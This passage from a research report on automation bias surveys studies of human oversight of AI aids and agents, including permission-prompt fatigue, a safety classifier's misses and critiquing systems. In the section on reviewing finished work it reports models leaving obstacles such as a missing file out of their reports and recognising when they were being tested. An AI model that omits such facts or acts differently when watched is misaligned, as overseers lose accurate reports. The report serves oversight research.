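| 3: money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4: AI answer always shown, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4: AI answer always shown, money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In the third study, without money at stake, people with AI answered 87% of the questions wrongly, compared with 40% for people without it. Of that 47-point rise, 30 points correspond to fewer people saying "I don't know" and 17 to fewer right answers. So the AI led some people to wrong answers when they would otherwise have said they didn't know, and some when they would have been right.

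Having money at stake helped a little. People consulted the AI less often (in the third study, 4.5 times in six questions instead of 5.3), and more of their answers were right. Even so, at the rates in the table, someone with AI in the third study would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for someone without it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to say "I don't know", but found no sign of this in any of the three studies.

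Relying on the AI's advice could have been sensible even though it was nearly always wrong, because participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions to defeat the model. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the advice was wrong too often for this to be sensible delegation, but someone whose chatbot is usually right has some reason to believe it about a film. In the second study, people with AI rated their confidence at about 75 out of 100, compared with 30 to 38 for those without. The payment rule made answering worthwhile whenever the chance of being right was above 50%, so answering was reasonable for people as confident as those with AI, although their confidence was mistaken.

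The results therefore strengthen the classic finding on commission errors and extend it to the decision whether to answer at all. AI may have lowered the confidence people require before they answer, or it may have made them more confident in their answers; the researchers leave the mechanism open. They did not test whether an AI that was usually right would reduce "I don't know" answers as much, or record whether participants looked for answers elsewhere.

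An answer of "I don't know" would at least warn the user to look further, but Marcoccia and colleagues describe language models as very unlikely to give one. The share of a model's answers that are wrong depends on how many questions it can answer correctly as well as how often it guesses at the rest. Suppose one model can answer 70 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 60% of the other 30. It will give 88 answers, of which 18, or about one in five, will be wrong. Another model can answer only 60 correctly but guesses wrongly on 5% of the other 40, so it will give 62 answers, of which two will be wrong. The first model is more useful to someone who can easily check the answers, and the second to someone who can't. Alarm designers face much the same choice when they set a threshold.

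Some work has no right answer to check against. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, describes a study in which people wrote with a chatbot's help. The opinions they expressed in their texts and the ones they held themselves both shifted towards those the model suggested. The flight-planning research found a similar influence on how pilots assessed a problem, so this classic finding seems to extend to language models.

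### When rejecting an answer means more work

Participants in the classic experiments could usually reject bad advice by pressing a different button, but someone who rejects a language model's draft may have to write another. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this extra work on 2,784 people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the experiment as evidence of automation bias.

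Each participant looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and judged whether a figure supposedly extracted by an AI was right. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the right one. As expected, those who had to supply a correction let more wrong figures through.

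But they also challenged fewer figures that were right. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the participants' characteristics. Extra work therefore made people more willing to accept the AI's figures without making them less accurate overall. This trade-off would be worse in a job where accepting a wrong figure does more harm than rechecking a right one. Neither group did especially well, since four of the seven scored figures were wrong and someone who rejected everything would have scored 57%.

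People's knowledge mattered more than how much they had to type. They caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they needed to understand the reporting rules to spot. These last errors resemble a language model's most worrying mistakes, which look plausible to anyone who doesn't know the subject.

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants completed a survey of their general attitudes to AI. Those more favourable to AI missed more of its errors, even after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. This is better evidence that attitudes play a role in complacency than most of the earlier trust studies provided, though it is still a correlation.

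Early errors, however, made no difference. Participants whose first three figures were all wrong performed about the same afterwards as those whose first three were all right. An early failure did make the Berlin students more careful, but they learned of it from a warning light, whereas Beck and colleagues' participants had to spot the early errors themselves. Users of language models usually have to do the same, so an early failure may protect them less than it did the Berlin students.

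### Users who choose what to delegate

In nearly all the classic studies, experimenters chose the task an aid was used for. With a language model, users choose. A user who learns what the model does well can give it those tasks and keep the others. But someone who delegates mainly what they find difficult is handing over the work they are least able to check. People who were poor at a task have also gained least from combining their judgement with an AI's.

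In the film experiments, people abandoned "I don't know" almost as completely when they had to ask for the AI's answer as when it appeared automatically, so being able to choose whether to see it did not protect them.

There is less evidence from ordinary work, and much of it is self-report. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues asked 319 knowledge workers for examples of how they used generative AI. People who were more confident in the AI reported thinking less critically about the task, while people who were more confident in their own ability reported thinking more critically. That fits the classic account of complacency, but nobody observed the work or scored the results. The false memories of Mosier's pilots are also a reason to doubt people's descriptions of their own checking.

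### New versions

A ship's autopilot may behave the same way for years, but developers replace language models every few months, so what a user has learned about one version's mistakes may not apply to the next. A more accurate model can even make the user and model perform worse together. Suppose a model is wrong in ten cases out of 100. The user recognises cases of this kind, handles all ten alone and gets one wrong. A new version is wrong in only five cases, but they are scattered among the 90 where the user has learned to trust the model. If the user still handles the same ten cases alone and accepts the model's answers in the rest, their joint errors rise from one to six, even though the new version makes half as many errors as the old one.

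Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed this effect in 2019 with a simple aid that judged whether products were defective. A language model's errors are far less regular, so its users may never have learned the old pattern well enough for a change to matter. Frequent updates could also disrupt complacency by reminding people that the system is unfamiliar. How these effects balance out for language models is untested.

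### Approving an agent's actions

An agent may take hundreds of steps to complete one request. If the user must approve each step, the agent is a decision aid that recommends actions. If it acts without approval and the user can only interrupt, the user is monitoring it like an officer watching an autopilot. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can work either way, and the company has published data on both.

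By default, Claude Code used to ask permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans.

The 97% proves little by itself, for the reason Moray and Inagaki gave about missed failures. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly attentive user will still approve 99.9% of all commands. The rejected plans don't prove vigilance either, since people may prefer to do the work another way.

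Better evidence comes from a controlled study in which Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

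This looks like a stronger version of the classic monitoring result, because the testers had to respond to the prompt that contained the danger. But they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they may have felt that nothing could go wrong. The decline over the session may also partly reflect who was left, if the people who reached 50 prompts were the ones who approved quickly. Anthropic was also using the study to justify a product change.

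That change gave another program most of the work of approving actions. In "auto mode", which became the default for many users in August 2026, a classifier checks each action and blocks those that seem destructive or irreversible. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers refused only six of the 116 that it let through. They would have refused about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's, so they were less likely to catch a dangerous command when the classifier had also missed it. Adding their judgement to the classifier's would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

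The software developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval, but notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He worries more about attackers who hide instructions in material the agent reads. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Auto mode also leaves people to handle the cases the classifier passes back, the kind of leftover job Bainbridge warned about.

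### From approving to interrupting

People were already moving away from step-by-step approval before the default changed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

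Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching and stepping in. The rise in interruptions is evidence against the simplest form of complacency, in which people stop looking. But the data don't include how often an interruption was needed, so they can't show what share of the agent's errors people caught. Only 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users who find an agent unhelpful may also stop using it long before their 750th session, which would change the mix of people at each level of experience.

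Among customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. One likely reason is that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Classic research on the degree of automation suggests that people will be less aware of what agents are doing when they supervise them less, but that research mostly covered much shorter sequences of actions.

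### What a reviewer of an agent needs

A watch officer had to compare a few instruments, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that someone overseeing an agent must know the task well enough to judge each decision, foresee its consequences, and keep track of the agent's goal, its plan and everything it has done. That person is usually also trying to finish their own work, while the agent produces reasoning, commands and results faster than anyone can read them. Mitchell and colleagues write that a person in the loop is useful only if that person can "independently see into the loop".

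People cope by taking shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both assumptions are often reasonable, but they fail if the agent departs from the plan or the tests don't cover the fault. Rejecting many poor plans doesn't protect a developer from either problem.

They also describe a way that poor oversight could reinforce itself. A tired reviewer approves work that is confident and easy to skim. If the developer treats approval as success when training the next model, that model will tend to produce more work of that kind, which is even harder to review critically. No experiment has yet demonstrated this feedback loop, and it depends on developers using approvals without checking them against some other measure of quality.

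Time also limits review. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), review capacity does not grow just because a group of agents can produce more code. If agents produce 20 changes a day and each takes half an hour to review properly, a developer with four hours can review eight of them properly or spend 12 minutes on each of the 20. The same work warns that a process can include a person who sees too little, arrives too late, lacks the resources to check or has no authority to stop anything.

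Almost all the research on oversight that this report draws on comes from before agents could work for long periods. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers using software agents, describes research on how people oversee AI in real settings as only beginning. The classic results are a guide to what may go wrong with long-running agents, but the size of the effects in that setting is unknown.

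### Reviewing finished work

A person who reviews only the finished product depends heavily on the agent's account of it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, warns that a reviewer may adopt the agent's framing of a result instead of testing it. The reviewer then checks whether the work matches the agent's description, much as the pilots in Case 3 tested alternatives against the forecast the computer had used. Some defects may also be invisible in the finished product.

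An agent's report can leave out the fact the reviewer needs. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, describes two tests where the new models failed more often than their predecessor to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that the models otherwise scored much like their predecessor on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so the results may not reliably show how often it leaves out obstacles in ordinary use.

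These omissions make people prone to omission errors of their own. The Royal Majesty's GPS receiver at least displayed "DR" in small letters when it lost the satellite signal, while an agent's report may contain no sign of trouble. The design researcher Donald Norman blamed such inadequate feedback for many problems with automation (see the next section). Suppose a manager asks an agent to summarise five contracts, but one file is missing. The agent summarises the other four and doesn't mention the fifth. Every sentence in the summary may be accurate, so even careful reading may not reveal the gap. A manager who has kept a list of the five contracts can find it in a few seconds.

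## Changing when and how advice is given

If the agent had reported the missing contract, the manager would not have needed a list to find the gap. Donald Norman argued for this kind of feedback decades before such agents existed. Other researchers have changed when advice arrives, or what it consists of, to give people more reason or opportunity to think. Several of these changes reduced errors in experiments, but most take time or lose part of the benefit of good advice.

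### Norman's argument about feedback

Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, blamed accidents on machines that handle normal conditions well but give people too little feedback, whereas critics in the 1980s often blamed too much automation. In 1985, for example, a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in its outer right engine. The autopilot corrected for the uneven thrust until it no longer could. By then the crew had no time to find the cause, and the plane fell 31,500 feet before they recovered it.

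In another incident, a second officer noticed fuel dropping in a tank he was not using. The captain then saw that the control wheel was turned to the right, because the autopilot had been compensating for a fuel leak that had left the plane about 2,000 pounds out of balance. The wheel had been in full view, but neither pilot had noticed its position. Norman later took part in an informal re-enactment in a NASA simulator, where the second officer also missed it despite having read the incident report.

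Norman imagined the captain handing control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The captain would have been just as removed from the controls, but the first officer would probably have mentioned having to correct more and more. Norman blamed the autopilot's lack of feedback, since a captain can hand over control and still be kept informed.

Norman's third case involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter plane crashed on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated, perhaps by a heart attack. The first officer had called out that the plane was too low and got no answer, but the captain seldom answered, so the silence was not alarming. The case supports Norman's claim that poor feedback alone can cause accidents. It also weakens his thought experiment, because human colleagues do not always supply the helpful remarks he imagined. He planned a formal experiment on the question,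 but the paper contains no measurements.

Norman thought designers left out feedback mainly because machines work without it. He considered adding alarms a poor remedy, since each one sounds at a single threshold and together they become a nuisance. He wanted machines to give continual, unobtrusive feedback, like the conversation of a good crew. A programmer could easily make an autopilot report one known problem, such as having to compensate more than usual. Reporting unforeseen problems would require software that could interpret its readings, and he acknowledged that nobody knew how to build it.

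Norman thought automation was at an awkward middle level, where it could take over control but couldn't handle every abnormality or explain what it was doing. He thought designers should make it either less intelligent or more so. In a later essay on self-driving cars, he described automation as most dangerous when it was "mostly there". Language models can now comment on their work in ordinary words, which removes one of the obstacles he described, but in OpenAI's tests they sometimes left out the fact that mattered.

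### A program that comments on blood tests

Feedback from a machine helps people supervise its work. In critiquing, the person does the work and the computer comments on apparent errors. The best-known test of critiquing took place in blood banks, where technologists check a patient's blood for antibodies that would attack donated red cells.

A technologist mixes the patient's serum with red cells from several donors, each with a known set of antigens, the surface markers that antibodies attack. If the serum does not react with cells that carry a certain antigen, the patient probably has no antibody to it, and the technologist can cross that antibody off. The technologist continues until the remaining candidates explain all the reactions. But a weak antibody may not react with cells that carry only a little of its antigen, so a technologist can cross off an antibody the patient does have.

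The Antibody Identification Assistant, or AIDA, supported this work as follows:

1. It displayed the results in a grid like the one technologists used on paper.
2. The technologist marked each antibody on the grid, for example as ruled out or likely.
3. The program compared each mark with its rules. If the technologist had crossed off an antibody on weak evidence, a message explained the problem, and the technologist could undo the mark or keep it.
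4. When the technologist gave a final answer, the program looked for skipped steps and for reactions that the answer did not explain.

An earlier version did part of the reasoning itself and led users into new errors on cases its knowledge didn't cover. In the critiquing version, the technologist formed a view of the evidence before a comment appeared.

Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, compared technologists who used the critiquing version of AIDA with technologists who had no decision support. Across four cases, the AIDA users made far fewer misdiagnoses (p < 0.000005), and they made none in three of the cases.

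In the fourth case, where the program's knowledge was incomplete, the critiquing group still did better, but Guerlain and colleagues describe this only as a "trend". The result gives no sign that the gaps in the program's knowledge harmed its users, which is encouraging after the experience with the earlier version. It is much weaker evidence that critiquing helps in such cases, and it comes from a single case. The experiment also did not directly test critiquing against recommendations, because the comparison group had no aid.

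Guerlain and colleagues attribute the result to people working through the case themselves, which gives them a basis for judging the computer's reasoning. In the flight-planning experiment, the pilots who saw the computer's route first had to build that basis with the suggestion already in front of them.

### What happens when the critic is wrong

In *Critiquing systems for decision support*, a review for Canada's defence research agency, Irandoust (2006) argues that a critiquing system can work with limited knowledge because it does not have to produce a complete solution. A program that has only the maximum safe dose of a drug can flag a prescription that exceeds it, even though the program cannot choose a treatment.

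This advantage depends on how the critic works. Irandoust distinguishes analytical critics, which check the user's solution for faults, from differential critics, which compare it with a solution of their own. A differential critic has to solve the problem itself, so it can be as brittle as a program that gives recommendations. If its solution is wrong, it will flag a correct answer as wrong.

A formula shows when a critic helps. Let *u* be the share of cases the person gets wrong before any comment, *d* the share of those errors that the critic detects, and *a* the share of valid criticisms that lead the person to the right answer. Let *f* be the share of right answers that the critic wrongly disputes, and *y* the share of those that the person then abandons. The final error rate is

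*E* = *u*(1 − *da*) + (1 − *u*)*fy*

Suppose a person errs in 10% of cases. In familiar conditions, the critic detects 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct answers. The person acts on 90% of valid criticisms and accepts 10% of mistaken ones. The person's error rate then falls to about 3.3%.

Now suppose conditions change, so that the critic detects only 20% of the errors and disputes 20% of the right answers. The error rate returns to 10%, the same as with no aid. But if the person gave in to 80% of the mistaken criticisms, the rate would be 22.6%. Critiquing therefore limits the damage only if people are willing to defend a right answer, which is easier when they have worked it out themselves.

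If people work less carefully because they expect the program to catch their mistakes, *u* rises and the benefit can disappear. In the unfamiliar conditions, with *u* at 15% and the person again resisting most mistaken criticism, the final rate would be 14%. People could come to treat the absence of a comment as approval, as the Royal Majesty's officers did with the absence of an alarm.

The main drawback of critiquing is that the person does the whole task and then also has to read the comments, so an employer who bought the software to save time may be disappointed. False criticism also takes time to answer, and people may learn to dismiss all criticism from the software.

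### A language model as critic

Arora and Singhal (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, tested a modern version of critiquing with Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi. A language model called AI Consult checked clinicians' notes and decisions during patient visits and flagged possible errors. It appeared only when needed and left the decision to the clinician.

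Independent physicians then rated the visits. Clinicians with access to the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. By the study's estimate, the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda and treatment errors in 29,000. Those figures imply that roughly 137,000 visits a year would involve a diagnostic error without the tool and about 115,000 with it.

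The result is important because it comes from ordinary care, where the model made real errors rather than planted ones. But the published averages do not show what happened when the tool was wrong. The tool also flagged problems in the notes, and better notes could make the same care look better to a physician rating it later. In a survey, all the clinicians who had the tool said it improved their care, but that does not show how often they rejected a mistaken comment.

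Arora and Singhal report that getting these results required fitting the design to the clinic's routine and actively encouraging clinicians to use it. When people are free to ignore a critic, its designers also have to persuade them to read it.

### Showing the situation instead of the response

Another option is to show the computer's assessment without a recommended action. This is called a status display, as opposed to a command display, which shows what to do. Leaving people to choose the response themselves is meant to make them think more about the evidence.

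Aircraft icing is a demanding test of a decision aid because ice on the wings and ice on the tail can cause stalls that require nearly opposite responses. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (2001), Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder randomly assigned 27 commercial pilots to a status display, a command display or no aid. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches, eight with wing ice, eight with tail ice and four with no ice. The aid was right 70% of the time.

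Pilots did better with either display than with no aid when the display was right, but worse when it was wrong. Sarter and Schroeder found that the harm was greater with the command display, and also when the icing condition was unfamiliar. They therefore suggested that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless designers can assume perfect reliability.

A chart published by Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), who were developing the icing system, shows how large the effects were. Pilots stalled in 30% of encounters with no aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. The chart does not separate the two displays. At 70% reliability, these figures give an overall stall rate of

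0.70 × 18% + 0.30 × 89% = 39%

which is worse than having no aid. If pilots behaved the same way at other levels of reliability, the aid would start to reduce stalls only once it was right about 83% of the time.

Pilots had little independent evidence for judging either display. In a survey by the same project, 93% of 386 airline pilots said they detected ice mainly by looking for it, but pilots cannot see the tail from the cockpit. A display that reports "tail ice" also gives the computer's conclusion, even though it does not tell the pilot what to do. Removing the command reduces the harm from a wrong diagnosis but does not make the diagnosis easier to check.

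Without a command, the pilot also needs time to work out a response from the diagnosis. Bragg and colleagues therefore recommend command displays for urgent problems such as a stall, even at the risk of some wrong actions. They prefer status displays when pilots have more time or when a wrong action would be very serious. These recommendations can conflict. In a stall near the ground, for example, the pilot has little time and a wrong action would be very serious. The study had only nine pilots per group, too few to determine which display is better in such cases.

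Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found a similar pattern in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*. People had to choose quickly which friendly unit should attack which enemy unit. One aid only organised the relevant information, while others ranked or recommended attacks. The aids were right in either 60% or 80% of trials.

Accurate aids made decisions faster and better. The extra harm from wrong recommendations, described earlier, appeared when the aids were 80% reliable. People had good reason to rely on the more reliable aid and little time to notice when it was wrong. The experiment supports the preference for status displays in a second task, but a laboratory simulation cannot show how much accuracy soldiers would lose in practice.

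### Offering several options

Some of Rovira's aids listed more than one possible attack, which still left the person a choice. Layton and colleagues proposed showing pilots the best route in each direction around a storm, which would also leave the choice to them.

A longer list can contain the right answer more often and still lead to worse decisions. Suppose a program's first choice is right in 80% of cases, and one of its first three is right in 95%. To do better than someone who always accepts the first choice, a person who chooses only from the three must pick the right answer more than 84% of the time when it is listed (0.80/0.95). A person who cannot tell the options apart would be better off seeing only the first.

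Layton and colleagues warned that users may also fixate on the options offered even when all of them are poor. That danger is greatest when the options share a false assumption. The flight planner would have treated the weather forecast as certain for every route it listed. Showing what happens to each route if the storm moves would expose that assumption, but adding another route calculated from the same forecast might not.

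Layton and colleagues suggested that the computer withhold routes that ran too near a developing storm, and that dispatchers and pilots review each other's plans. They wanted users to keep the tools for making their own plans, because pilots legitimately differed over how much time and fuel to give up for safety. They based these recommendations on an experiment in which the computer suggested a single route, so they did not test whether offering several would have helped.

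### Deciding before seeing the advice

A designer can also withhold the advice until the person has thought about the problem. This is one kind of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes people think before they can see or accept advice.

There is a statistical reason to get an independent answer first. Suppose a person and an AI each estimate a quantity, with equally large errors that are unrelated and have no consistent direction. Averaging the two estimates halves the variance, the average squared error. If the errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the average is

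*σ*²(1 + *ρ*)/2

where *σ*² is the variance of either estimate alone. If seeing the AI's number first raises the correlation from 0 to 0.8, averaging removes only 10% of the variance instead of 50%. The person's estimate still looks like a second opinion, but it contains little new information.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three forcing steps with 199 people, who chose ingredients to reduce the carbohydrates in meals. Some made a decision before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. People followed fewer wrong suggestions with these steps than when the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately.

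The steps reduced overreliance but didn't eliminate it, and people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefit was larger for people who generally enjoy demanding thought. A company that adds these steps might therefore find that its customers dislike them, and that they help least with customers who are least inclined to check the advice.

More recent results with language models suggest that the kind of step people must take before seeing the AI's answer matters. Having to request the answer did little to protect people in the film-question experiments. People can press a button to reveal an answer with almost no effort and without forming an opinion about the question.

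People can also start completing a required step out of habit, as they did with Claude Code's permission prompts. Those prompts appeared after the agent had chosen its action, so they do not directly test whether it helps to have people decide before seeing advice. But they suggest that designers should measure how well a required step works after people have completed it hundreds of times.

Designers could reserve such steps for the choices that matter most. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) applies them to the plans an AI proposes before it helps with a piece of writing, and examines trust, overreliance and people's sense of their own critical thinking. The plan is a sensible place to intervene because one mistaken assumption there can affect every later paragraph. However, questioning the plan will not catch errors the AI introduces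 only while carrying it out.

If a task takes 20 minutes alone and two minutes with an AI's answer, a person who must first make a full decision alone saves no time. Deciding first may be worthwhile for a cancer diagnosis, but few people would accept it for a routine email. A quicker compromise is to write down what a good answer must contain before seeing the AI's. The manager did this by listing five contracts, which took much less time than summarising them.

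### Explanations and the cost of checking

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, found that explaining an AI's answers made people more likely to accept them, whether they were right or wrong. Many researchers had expected explanations to let people spot an AI's mistakes. Participants judged the tone of reviews and answered logic questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Working with the AI improved their accuracy, but explanations did not improve it further.

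A comparison of costs helps explain this. Suppose an AI is wrong with probability *p*, an undetected error costs *L* minutes of later work, and a check that would catch any error takes *v* minutes. Checking saves time on average only if

*v* < *pL*

If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases and each error wastes 120 minutes, a check is worth at most 12 minutes. Checking by redoing the task takes 20 minutes, so a person who wants to save time will accept the answer unchecked. An explanation that cuts the check to three minutes makes checking worthwhile. An explanation that takes 20 minutes to verify saves no time, and if it sounds convincing, it may lead the person to underestimate the AI's error rate.

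An explanation helps people catch errors only if it lets them check the answer with less effort than doing the task. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), with five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. In a hard maze, a path drawn to the suggested exit is much easier to check than the maze is to solve, because people only have to look for a place where the path crosses a wall. These explanations reduced overreliance on the AI in hard mazes but made little difference in easy ones, which people could solve about as quickly as they could check the path.

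Few answers are this easy to check. A diagnosis is not, even if a language model explains it in several fluent paragraphs. A computer program is sometimes easier to check, because a test can show that it fails without anyone having to understand the code.

For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues first watched people think aloud as they used a language model to answer factual questions. They then ran a controlled experiment with 308 people to separate the effects of the features that had influenced the first group. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, as they had in Bansal's study of older systems. People relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies.

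Both exceptions fit the argument about the effort of checking. A source can let a reader answer a hard question by finding a sentence, and a reader can notice a contradiction without knowing the subject. But a source helps only if the reader can get access to it and understand it, and checking a 200-page source may again take more time than people are willing to spend. Contradictions are useful warnings, but a wrong explanation may not contain any.

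### Displayed confidence

An aid could also tell people which answers to check. Suppose it gives 100 answers, ten of which are wrong, and labels 20 of the 100 "low confidence". If eight of the wrong answers are in that group, someone who checks only those 20 can find 80% of the errors. Checking 20 answers at random would find 20% of the errors on average.

John McGuirl and Sarter tested such a display with pilots in a 2006 study of the icing aid. Some pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while others saw its confidence change during the flight. Pilots who saw these changes had fewer stalls and were more likely to reverse a response when the aid's confidence fell. Unlike an overall reliability figure, the display gave them a reason to doubt a particular piece of advice.

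A language model's answers can be worded to show uncertainty. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with an AI's help. When the AI's answers began with a first-person expression of uncertainty, people agreed with the AI less often and answered correctly more often. This wording reduced overreliance on wrong answers but did not eliminate it.

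In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated how often the models' answers were right when they saw the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the models' internal confidence, people became better at judging which answers were right.

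Judging an aid's answers better does not guarantee better decisions, because people still need a way to resolve their doubts. A student who learns that an answer is uncertain can look it up, but a pilot may have to act at once. If an aid marks too many answers as uncertain, people may ignore the warnings, as they do with frequent false alarms.

The display is least dependable when people most need it, because a brittle aid can make confident mistakes when conditions change. More errors will then fall outside the "low confidence" group, and the label will direct people's attention away from them, much as highlighting did when it failed to mark a pair of aircraft on course to collide. In the example, two wrong answers carried no warning, and a person who checks only the "low confidence" group will accept both.

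## Training, accountability and tests with a failing aid

An aid cannot warn people of every error. Employers can train people to look for the errors it misses, have them do some of the work by hand, or hold them accountable for the result. They can also test in advance how people cope when the aid fails.

### Meeting failures in training

The simplest training is to tell people that an aid can be wrong. Two Berlin experiments from 2008 used the simulated life-support system described earlier to compare people who had only been told this with people who had also seen the aid fail during practice.

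In the experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, some participants saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during practice. They later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than participants who had only heard that it might fail. The effect on commission errors, in which people follow a wrong diagnosis, is much less certain. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of participants, five out of 24, made this error in the test. If the two groups were the same size, the difference between them could have been statistically significant only if all five people were in one group. The later experiment with 88 students is better evidence that seeing a wrong diagnosis early makes people less likely to follow another.

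In the other experiment, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, 2008) used missed alarms instead. For half of the 23 engineering students, the aid failed to report two of the ten faults during practice, and the experimenter told them afterwards how well they had detected faults. In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly, then missed one, later missed another, and finally gave a wrong diagnosis.

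| | Only heard that the aid could fail | Met missed alarms in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Missed the first unreported fault | 80% | 18% |
| Missed the second unreported fault | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about three-quarters | about three-quarters |

Practice with missed alarms made people watch the system more closely while the aid was silent, and most of them caught the first fault it missed. It did not change how they checked the aid's diagnoses, and both groups opened about 60% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis. Practice with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more carefully but did not make them watch more closely between alarms.

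The groups were tiny (the 80% and 18% are apparently eight people out of 10 and two out of 11), but a difference that large would seldom arise by chance (p < 0.01). Practice and test took place on the same day, so the results don't show how long the benefit lasts. People who had only heard about failures did almost as well as the others on the second missed alarm, presumably because they had learned from the first, but training lets people experience that first failure where it can't hurt anyone.

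Training therefore needs to include each kind of failure that people will have to catch. That is feasible for an aid with an alarm and a diagnosis, but not for a language model that people use for hundreds of kinds of task. It is not known whether practice with a few of the model's failures would help people catch others, and the Berlin results are not encouraging.

Teaching people about automation bias has also helped only in part. In the 2000 experiment that compared pairs with people working alone, Skitka and colleagues trained some students on automation bias and the errors it causes. Those students made fewer commission errors but no fewer omission errors. A recommendation gives people something to doubt, but when the aid misses an alarm, nothing reminds them of their training.

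### Handing the task back

Bainbridge had recommended that operators control a process by hand for a short period in each shift, mainly to preserve their skills. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested whether a period of manual work also improves monitoring. The study used the same kind of flight simulation as the 1993 experiment, in three half-hour sessions, with a computer monitoring the engine gauges.

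In the first 40 minutes, all three groups detected few of the computer's failures. One group then took over the gauges for ten minutes before returning them to the computer. In a second group, only people who had been monitoring poorly had to take over. A comparison group kept the automation throughout. Once the automation was back on, both groups that had used manual control detected significantly more failures than before.

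The selective version also worked, so an employer may not need to interrupt people who are already monitoring well. But the experiment does not show why the period of manual work helped. It may have reminded people what a fault looks like, or shown them that the gauges needed watching.

Systems that shift work between person and machine in this way are called adaptive automation. *The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993) describes the US Navy's research on them for fighter cockpits in the early 1990s. The Navy mainly wanted to keep the pilot's workload at a suitable level, and the machine could change who did a task either after an event in the mission or when the pilot's performance dropped. Johnson's meta-analysis of studies from 2000 to 2025, *Teaming with Technology*, found that adaptive automation reliably reduces workload and moderately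 improves performance and safety. That supports the general approach, but taking work away from a busy pilot is different from handing work back to an inattentive one.

When people work without an aid, they lose whatever it would have contributed. In the earlier invented example, AI helped radiologists find about 45 more of every 1,000 cancers. If they read a tenth of examinations without it, they would miss four or five of those 45. To make up for this, the practice would have to help them find at least that many more cancers in the remaining examinations.

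### Planting test items in live work

Airports test baggage screeners during normal work. Software inserts the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag, then displays a message that it was a test, whether or not the screener spotted it. Supervisors can use the results to measure detection, because real weapons are too rare to provide a score.

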